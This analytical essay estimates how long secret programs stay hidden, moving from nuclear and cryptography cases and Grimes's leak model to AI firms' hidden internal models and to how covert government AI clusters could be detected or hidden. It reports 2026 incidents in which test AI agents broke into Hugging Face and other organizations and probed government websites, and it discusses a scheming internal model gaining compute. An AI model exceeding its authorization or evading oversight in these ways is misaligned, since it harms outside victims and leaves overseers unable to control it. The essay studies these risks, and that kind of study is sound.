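| Soviet atomic test of 1949 | Foreign air samples | 5 days | Announcement by a rival | 25 days |
| Dimona reactor | Foreign photographs | Under 1 | Press leak | About 3 |
| Biopreparat | Accident at an army laboratory | About 6 | Defection | About 19 |
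| South African bomb | Foreign satellite | About 3 | Acknowledgement | About 19 |
| Iraqi enrichment | Foreign tracking of purchases | 5 to 7 | Defection and inspection, after a war | About 9 |
| North Korean enrichment | Foreign tracking of purchases | 12 at most | Acknowledgement | More than 10 |
| Natanz | Leak by an exile group | About 2 | Inspection | About 3 |
| Al Kibar | Foreign satellite | About 5 | Espionage | About 6 |
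| Fordow | Foreign intelligence | 3 at most | Acknowledgement, before an expected exposure | 3 at most |
| Colossus | Rediscovery | 2 to 3 | Acknowledgement | 32 |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Rediscovery | 6.4 | Acknowledgement | About 28 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Rediscovery | About 16 | Acknowledgement | About 20 |
| Staged hydrogen bomb | Rediscovery | About 3 | Rediscovery by a journalist | About 28 |

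Foreign detection was the most common way a secret first came out, with nine cases, and in six of them a rival noticed something within about three years. Espionage came first only twice, both times very early, though the table can't include spies who have never been identified. Press leaks took two to nine years where the start date is known, and rediscovery took two to sixteen.

Official acknowledgement was the final cause of disclosure in 20 of the 33 cases, and it usually came late. The 18 of those programs with a usable start date stayed secret for a median of a little over 20 years. Those acknowledged much sooner were mostly cases where the government had a use for openness or little choice about it, such as the B-2, the F-117 and Fordow.

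Thirty-three cases are few to divide among eight causes. Accidents and money were each the first cause in only one case, so the table can't show how long either usually takes. The cases are also not independent, since 22 are American and 15 of those are aircraft or satellites, many of them run by the same few offices. Some entries could change as archives open. If the reported tip to the Soviet Embassy was real, Moscow learned about Azorian before the *Los Angeles Times* did, and the first cause was an informant.

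## Can the odds of a secret lasting be calculated?

The 33 cases show how particular secrets ended, but not how likely a new one is to last. The best-known attempt to calculate such odds comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes set out to show that a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing would need so many people to keep quiet that someone would already have talked. His formula uses only the number of people who know a secret, the time that has passed and a leak rate per person, so it could apply equally well to a weapons laboratory or an AI company.

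### Grimes's model

Grimes assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that one leak ends the secret. He leaves out discovery by outsiders.

If the chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − p, the chance that N people all stay quiet is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

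φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen independently at random moments, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that the secret has come out by year t is

L = 1 − e^(−φt),

where e is about 2.718.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American scandals that employees had exposed. One was PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet users' data, which Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The third was the FBI's continued use of forensic methods after one of its scientists had told it they were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for the lowest p that fits.

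| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He adopted the lowest rate, 4.09 in a million, to favor the conspirators. Even so, a group can have only about 2,500 members if it is to keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent for five years. The limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

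### The published correction

The formula assumes that the number of people who know the secret stays the same. Grimes also used it for secrets about a single past event, where the group shrinks as its members die. For each year, he used the number still alive as if it had been the number all along. As a result, the calculated chance that a group of 5,000 had been exposed rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell.

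The probability of exposure by a given year can't fall over time, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared the falling curve to dead patients coming back to life. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of φ over all the years up to t, so that each year counts the people alive at the time. Under the corrected formula, the risk for a single event passes 5 percent within ten years if about 1,328 people know, up from his original figure of around 650. He said that his conclusions stood because they rested on groups of constant size, and the critics agreed that the error did not affect such groups.

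A smaller problem affects groups whose size stays constant, too. The formula uses φ, a probability, as if it were a rate. Because a probability can't be more than 1, the expected number of leaks in the model never exceeds one a year. Under the model, a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calculated in weeks instead of years and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95 percent chance of coming out within 45 weeks. His 2016 calculation gave more than three years for a similar plot involving 714,000 people. Most of that difference comes from the choice of time unit, which hardly matters for groups of a few thousand.

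### Two examples

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the government kept it from the public for a little over three years. With Grimes's rate, φ is 0.40 a year, so φt over three years is 1.20, which gives a 70 percent chance of exposure. Calculating by the week instead of by the year raises this to 78 percent.

But most of those workers did not know what they were helping to make. A commenter on *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a 2016 blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that a few dozen people understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more knew that it involved atoms. If N is 1,000, the chance of exposure over three years falls from 70 percent to about 1 percent. The source is weak, but any plausible estimate of how many people understood the project would lower the chance about as much.

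The Manhattan Project also contradicts the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. The Army counted more than 1,500 leaks, about a thousand times as many as Grimes's rate would predict even if 125,000 people had worked there for the full three years. Yet none of those leaks revealed the bomb to the public.

If 1,000 people at a company know about an unreleased product, Grimes's rate gives a 0.4 percent chance of a leak within a year. That is about one leak every 245 years, which few people who have worked at a large company would believe.

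The rate is so low partly because Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, though he acknowledged that far fewer probably did. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests the number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and the company's chance of a leak within a year would be 29 percent, compared with 20 percent using the FBI rate.

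NSA staff also hold security clearances and can go to prison for leaking. A company employee mostly risks a job and a lawsuit, may soon work for a competitor, and in the AI industry probably knows people who would want to hear about a new model. Grimes used the lowest leak rate, which was reasonable for his purpose because it made his case against conspiracy theories harder to prove. But using that rate for a company would greatly overestimate how long it can keep a secret.

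### What else is wrong with the rate?

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that several of Grimes's other choices made secrets look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin had become a known cure and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen objects that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Starting from 1932 would by itself cut the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

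Hagen also shows that people had tried to expose two of the three scandals before anyone succeeded. Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, and others wrote to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* about Tuskegee, but nothing happened. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data on a vast scale. Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had documents. How long a secret lasts therefore depends on whether leakers have proof and are believed, as well as on how many people know it.

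Hagen's points lower the rate and Robbins's point about headcounts raises it. Together, they show that the rate can't be estimated from the three scandals even to within a factor of a hundred.

### The secrets that never came out

Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, and he admitted that this might make his estimated leak rate too high. Hagen considers this a serious flaw, because nobody knows how many secrets have lasted. He cites the philosopher David Coady, who notes that nobody can name a secret that people are still keeping successfully, however many there may be.

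This is selection bias, and it makes the typical secret weapons program look shorter-lived than it was, too.

Censored cases, where the secrecy hasn't ended, are the easier part of the problem because their minimum duration is known. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study patients who are still alive when a trial ends, uses those minimums instead of discarding them.

In an invented example, three of five secret programs were revealed after 2, 4 and 8 years, and the other two are still secret after 5 and 10 years. The median for the three revealed programs is 4 years. Counting the other two as if they were revealed today raises the median to 5 years, which is still too short.

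The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the endings in order, calculates the share of programs still secret at each age that stayed secret past it, and multiplies these shares together. At 2 years, four of five programs stay secret, or 80 percent. At 4 years, three of the remaining four do, which lowers the estimate to 60 percent (80 percent times three quarters). The 5-year program then drops out of the count but isn't treated as an ending. At 8 years, one of the remaining two stays secret, which lowers the estimate to 30 percent. The estimate first falls below half at 8 years, so the median is 8 years, twice the figure from the finished cases alone.

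### An estimate from the historical cases

Sixteen historical programs have start and discovery dates clear enough to use. For Dimona, the table treats the United States as the adversary. A plus sign marks a program that foreign governments are known to have learned of only from an announcement or the press. Such a program is a censored case, because nobody knows how much longer it would have escaped foreign intelligence.

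| Program | Years to adversary knowledge | Years to public report |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0 | 3.4 |
| U-2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Natanz | 2 | 2 |
| Dimona | 3 | 3 |
| South African bomb | 3 | 3 |
| Fordow | 3 | 3 |
| B-2 | 3+ | 3 |
| CORONA | 3.9 | Not established |
| Azorian | 5.7+ | 5.6 |
| Al Kibar | 6 | 6 |
| Iraqi enrichment | 9 | 9 |
| NRO | 9.4+ | 9.4 |
| F-117 | 9.9+ | 6.7 |
| Bird of Prey | 10+ | 10 |
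| Biopreparat | 16 | 19 |
| Tacit Blue | 18+ | 18 |

The start dates of the nuclear programs are approximate, and several durations, such as Fordow's, are upper limits. The F-117's two figures differ because press speculation about a stealth fighter doesn't show that the Soviets knew of one.

Foreign governments discovered ten of the programs for themselves, after a median of 3 years. Including the six censored cases with the Kaplan–Meier method doubles the median to 6 years. The 95 percent confidence interval, which measures how far chance could have moved the result, starts at 3 years and has no upper limit because too few programs lasted long enough to set one. The estimate also depends on which programs are included. It leaves out Have Blue and North Korea's enrichment program because their dates are vaguer, and adding them at their longest plausible durations raises the median to 9 years.

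The 15 dated programs were publicly reported after a median of 5.6 years, with a confidence interval of 3 to 9.4 years. A third were reported within about 3 years, and a fifth took 10 years or more. Adding Have Blue and North Korea raises the median only to 6 years.

The two medians are close, but this doesn't show that rivals and the public usually learn at the same time, because in six of the 16 cases the public date is the only evidence of when a rival knew. Where there is separate evidence, the rival sometimes knew years before the public, as with the U-2 and the Manhattan Project.

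None of the 15 programs became public in much less than two years. If the yearly risk of exposure were constant and the median the same, about three should have. This is evidence against Grimes's assumption of a constant risk, although a program that starts small and then hires thousands of people would show the same pattern. The risk that using a weapon will expose it also comes late in a program.

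Survival analysis can't account for programs that nobody outside has heard of, and the table includes only programs that have become public. This could distort the results most for recent programs, because one that began in 2010 can appear only if it came out within 16 years. But the ten programs with public dates that began before 1980 have had more than 45 years to come out, and they too stayed hidden for a median of about five and a half years. This is mildly reassuring, and it fits Baker's view that few nuclear programs have stayed unknown.

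The estimate still depends on how many programs are missing from the list. If five more had begun and never become public, the median time to public report would be about 8 years instead of 5.6. If there were 15 such programs, as many as are on the list, the median would be at least 19 years.

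## How long do AI companies keep new capabilities secret?

The weapons programs in that estimate stayed out of the press for a median of more than five years. AI companies have hidden new models for much less time, from about a month to a little over a year in the cases with usable dates. One reason is that the companies meant to sell most of these models, and a product launch would have ended the secret.

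*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The day this begins is the best start date for an AI secret, because from then on the company is using something that outsiders lack. Companies rarely publish that date, and Stix and colleagues could find only a few examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not present it to the public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that his company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

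### Claude Mythos

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, there were signs during training that it would be very capable. Before giving most staff access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. Employees started using an early version on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

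The secret came out by accident on 26 March. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The software behind the company's blog made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting. In one file, a draft announcement, Anthropic described Mythos as its most powerful model by far and warned that it was well ahead of every other model at cyberattacks. When Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company closed the data store, blamed "human error" and confirmed it was testing a new model with some early customers.

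The public therefore found out 30 days after first internal use, and the official acknowledgement came the same day. The full announcement followed on 7 April, 42 days after first use. The leak probably brought the news forward by a few weeks at most, since the draft already had a publication date. No insider had to talk for the leak to happen, so a leak rate per person, like the one in Grimes's formula, would not have predicted it.

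Some outsiders knew about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions that many partner companies had already used Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic had also discussed the model's cyber abilities with American officials, but did not say when those talks began.

The leak revealed that Mythos existed and roughly what it could do. In April Anthropic added evidence, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It kept many other flaws secret until someone could fix them, but published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the hidden text, so it could later prove what it had known.

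Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. In June it released a later model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, refuses many requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has those restrictions lifted. The public therefore got a restricted version of this kind of model about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first used one.

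### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models stayed partly hidden for longer. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI trained them to do this well by trial and error. In November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported a breakthrough at OpenAI called Q*, which could reportedly solve school mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry. The company released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, almost ten months after the first reports.

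Even then OpenAI did not publish its training method, and it hid most of what the model wrote while reasoning, partly so that competitors could not train on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and described how the model was trained. The design stayed secret for a little over four months after the release of o1-preview.

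Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb and public-key cryptography, where others moved quickly once they knew the problem could be solved. But DeepSeek's work may not have been fully independent. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

### The unreleased model that solved mathematics problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move, and claimed to settle one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" (quoted in Im, *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, 2026). OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only five days earlier, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so its best product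 was already behind what its researchers had.

OpenAI was using the new model by 1 September, so it stayed secret for at least seven days, and probably longer. Later that month, OpenAI said an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, said the company was still working to release the model responsibly.

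OpenAI chose to reveal this model, presumably because it wanted credit for the proof. If it had used the model only to improve its own software, outsiders would have had no comparable sign that it existed.

The same episode shows how quickly a rumor can now end a lead. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on a related problem and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. The company heard rumors on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first ones started. Willison estimates that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

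The breakthrough stayed secret for 17 days before rumors reached a rival, which had its own result four days later. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method. The comparison is loose because the rival teams proved different things. Buckmaster and Alpöge's result was about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. OpenAI denied having seen their work, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had used its coding tool throughout the project, and the company could not rule out that anonymized data from their sessions had helped train its models.

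Something similar happened after 26 October, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had made progress on the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics. A committee of five outside physicists later published computer code that checks the proof's logic but held back the 1,147-page written version. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, nobody had explained why. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, reports that other groups were using AI agents to write similar explanations within hours of the code's release. The post also calls OpenAI's claims about the result extremely misleading, but that doesn't affect the point about secrecy.

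### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next version of Astra, GPT-6.1, became known because the company decided not to release it. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said it did this because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI's staff began using GPT-6.1, so they can't measure how long it was hidden.

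| Model | Earliest known internal use | What ended the secret | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Official presentation, early 2024 | More than a year |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Unknown | Press reports, November 2023 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Accidental exposure, 26 March 2026 | 30 days |
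| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September 2026 | Official announcement, 8 September 2026 | At least 7 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Press report, 28 September 2026 | Unknown |

Like the historical tables, this one would miss a model that a company used internally and then replaced without mentioning it.

### How long did incidents go unreported?

Companies also decide how soon to report accidents with their models. In 2026, test versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got into other organizations' computer systems several times, and the companies took anywhere from days to months to report it.

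Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, so the earliest intrusion may have gone unreported for three months or more.

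OpenAI discovered another incident on 20 September and reported it within five days. By then, the company had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press.

The victim made the fastest disclosure. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's delay was deliberate, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. Army investigators had the same problem in 1944, when they wrongly believed they had stopped the atomic spies.

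### What is a month of secrecy worth?

A delay of a few months would have been trivial for a spy satellite, but it matters more in AI because rivals catch up and models improve quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. It later estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. Both figures compare released models, so if a company uses a model internally before releasing it, its real lead is longer by about that much time. For example, a leading company that kept a model to itself for six months would be roughly nine months ahead of open-weight models.

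The other question is how much models improve in that time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are closer to four months. With a four-month doubling time, a model one month ahead could do tasks about 19 percent longer, and a model six months ahead could do tasks almost three times as long.

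These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by spring 2026. A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as useful. Still, the figures suggest that keeping a capability secret for half a year could now matter a good deal.

### Could a company hide an AI that speeds up its own research?

The most valuable thing to hide would be a model that does AI research. If it helped build a better model, which then helped build the next, capabilities might grow very fast. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay from 2025, argues that it is somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could keep one secret.

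Developing a frontier model takes hundreds of people, and it is hard for that many to keep a secret. If AI systems did most of the work, a very small team of senior scientists could direct thousands of them, so fewer people would have to keep the secret just as it became more important. The company could also record everything the AI systems wrote and erase their memories, which human researchers would never accept.

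The company could reassign the researchers it no longer needed, since a wave of departures would attract attention. It could also use AI to watch for employees trying to leak. Groves's compartmentalization slowed the Manhattan Project, according to many of its scientists. The essay suggests that AI assistants could avoid much of that delay by giving employees exactly the information each task required.

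A company might try to keep a new capability secret because it fears that a foreign government would steal the model, that competitors would speed up, or that its own government would shut the project down or take it over.

The essay also discusses the main objections. Companies need customers for revenue and perhaps for training data, but the author replies that a company could sell weaker models to the public and give a few rich industries, such as finance, limited access to its best ones. A famous product also helps a company hire talented researchers, but this would matter less if AI did most of the research.

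The essay's conclusion about investors is less certain. Its middle estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But those investors could see the tunnel plans or use ChatGPT. The need for money probably pushes companies toward disclosure even more strongly now. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days from listing its shares. A listed company has to tell shareholders the main risks to its business.

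An employee could also raise the alarm. The essay predicts that the public would dismiss a researcher who announced that the intelligence explosion had begun, because people in the industry often make dramatic claims. A commenter replied that a whistleblower could bring proof, such as the model's research output or internal messages, and the author partly accepted this. The NSA leaks support the commenter's point, because Snowden's documents raised the alarm when Klein's claims had not.

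The last objection is that outsiders would notice the computing, since data centers are large and use a lot of power. The author answers that the company would have built most of them beforehand, and that a data center running secret AI researchers looks the same as one running a chatbot. Outsiders might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers seemed to need, but only if they knew how much computing its models used. Hiding the data centers themselves is harder, and is mainly a problem for governments.

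Most of these replies work better for a few months than for several years. The author similarly asks whether society would notice in time if the whole process took only a few months.

Events since 2025 have weakened the essay's assumption that AI workers would be easier to contain than people. Test models reached outside websites repeatedly in 2026, and OpenAI resumed training its best models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. An AI workforce can therefore expose its owner, as the Hugging Face attack did. Other events have strengthened the essay. Its author wrote in 2025 that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but Mythos and the mathematics model were both much better, at least for a while.

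### The risks of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues, who mostly work at the safety organization Apollo Research, worry more about what could go wrong while a company keeps a model secret than about how long the secrecy lasts. They describe two dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could work on its successors and gain access to computing power before anyone noticed. Or a company could gain so much power from internal models that it threatened democratic institutions, without the public or the government knowing.

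They argue that internal models may have weaker safeguards than released ones. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, its training data and the systems meant to monitor it. The company also has less reason to fix problems that customers won't see.

Their recommendations include testing models for deception before internal use, limiting which employees can use them, and setting up a board to oversee internal deployment. They also want companies to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

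Companies have since adopted parts of this. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos before using it internally, and both the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have sections on internal deployment. But the companies published these documents when they released or announced the models, after the secret period had ended. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

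### Which laws require disclosure?

No American federal law seems to require a company to reveal that it has a powerful internal model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest. It makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

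Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. The definition mostly concerns death, injury or a serious increase in catastrophic risk, so a test model that broke into a website might not qualify. Developers don't have to publish detailed reports on a model until they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

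The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the European market will pass a set amount of training computation. The company may have to do this before releasing the model. The act largely exempts research done before a model goes on sale, and most of its duties probably wouldn't apply to a model that a company used only for its own purposes.

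California's law also bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the researchers most likely to notice a sudden acceleration. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but it does not seem to have become law.

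Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act. Unlike California's act, these rules also protect people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

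## How long could a government hide a large AI project?

A covert AI project is a large AI development effort that a government hides from other governments. California can make companies report on the AI models they use internally, but nobody can make a government tell its rivals what it is building. Other governments would have to find the project themselves. No such project has been confirmed, so there are no past durations to measure. The evidence comes instead from how well outsiders can already find AI chips and data centers, and from estimates of how much a government could hide if it cheated on an agreement to limit AI.

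### What would give a project away?

Developers train frontier models by running tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the chips' combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Before training can start, a government has to buy the chips, build or convert a site, connect a power supply, install cooling and hire engineers who can run a system that large. The site produces heat and noise and draws electricity steadily only once the chips are running.

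| Trace | When it appears | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Before work starts | Resellers can obscure the final buyer |
| Other procurement | Before work starts | Orders may not show what the equipment is for |
| Construction and cooling equipment | Before work starts | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Specialist staff | Before work starts, then throughout | Small sites employ few people |
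| Electricity use | Mostly after work starts | Factories and other data centers also use power day and night |
| Heat, noise and vibration | After work starts | Sensors usually have to be close |
| Repairs and deliveries | After work starts | They look routine on land |

The early traces are more useful to a rival that wants to stop a project, because they appear while it can still act. The late ones mostly help confirm that a suspicious site is a working data center, and neither kind shows what the chips are computing.

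Procurement records can reveal a lot about AI purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military has been acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists contracts at Chinese universities, including one for a facial recognition server at a university for ethnic minorities. These records show how much buyers give away when they don't try very hard to hide ordinary purchases, but a covert project would be unlikely to advertise for bids.

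### How many chips can outsiders trace?

Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The US House Select Committee on China writes that China still cannot make frontier chips at the scale or quality it wants. A covert project would therefore probably depend on chips from companies that know roughly how many they have sold.

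*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

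They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous because reaching it would require one government to own every missing chip and put them all in one place. Such a cluster would need at least a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The true maximum is probably much lower, but nobody can tell how much lower from public data.

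Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for the largest sites.

Smugglers can move many AI chips before anyone counts them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite US restrictions on sales of advanced chips. Its middle estimate was 140,000. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which covers a longer period, is equivalent to several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips. Both groups had to infer their totals from partial evidence, and CNAS's highest figure is more than ten times its lowest.

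Even so, the middle CNAS estimate is enough chips for a 100,000-chip cluster, and it was published months after the shipments. The smuggled chips may not have been gathered into a single project. The Decoder describes a planned data center in the Chinese desert for thousands of advanced chips, but notes that Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralized buying for it. Local authorities were openly offering the site free electricity and subsidies, so it was hardly a secret. The smuggling estimates show a weakness in the chip records, but a covert project that exploits it is still hypothetical.

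### What can satellites see?

From above, a data center mostly looks like a large, plain building, but its cooling equipment distinguishes it. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing that much usually takes rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the site looks odd because it needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters but has a field of cooling towers beside it. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

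A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the hardware fits in a 12-meter shipping container, cooled by outdoor units like those on nearly half of American commercial buildings.

| Site size in H100-equivalents | Power for the chips and servers | If nobody tries to hide it | If someone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts or more | Easy to find | Hard to hide, though possible |
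| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from other buildings | Very hard to find |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outward sign | Very hard to find |

The 10,000 figure comes mainly from one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to fix a threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten say. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they can probably find smaller sites than the public can. But the sites in the test were known data centers that presumably nobody had disguised.

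Electricity records could help narrow the search. A data center draws almost the same power at midnight as at noon, unlike an office. But there are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Investigators would also need the power company's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get in a rival country.

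Other sensors work better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site. Seismic instruments can pick up the vibration of machinery underground, where cameras are useless, but only if someone places the instruments nearby. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

Satellite images may also fail to reveal the purpose of even a large site. Governments photographed the reactors at Dimona and Al Kibar for years without knowing what they were for, and a secret AI project could run inside a publicly known data center.

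### Could a data center hide under the sea?

Companies have put computers on the seabed, mainly because cold water makes cooling cheap. Microsoft ran 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial server pods off Hainan. Satellites can't see through 35 meters of seawater, so a monitoring agency might reasonably worry that a rival could hide a cluster there.

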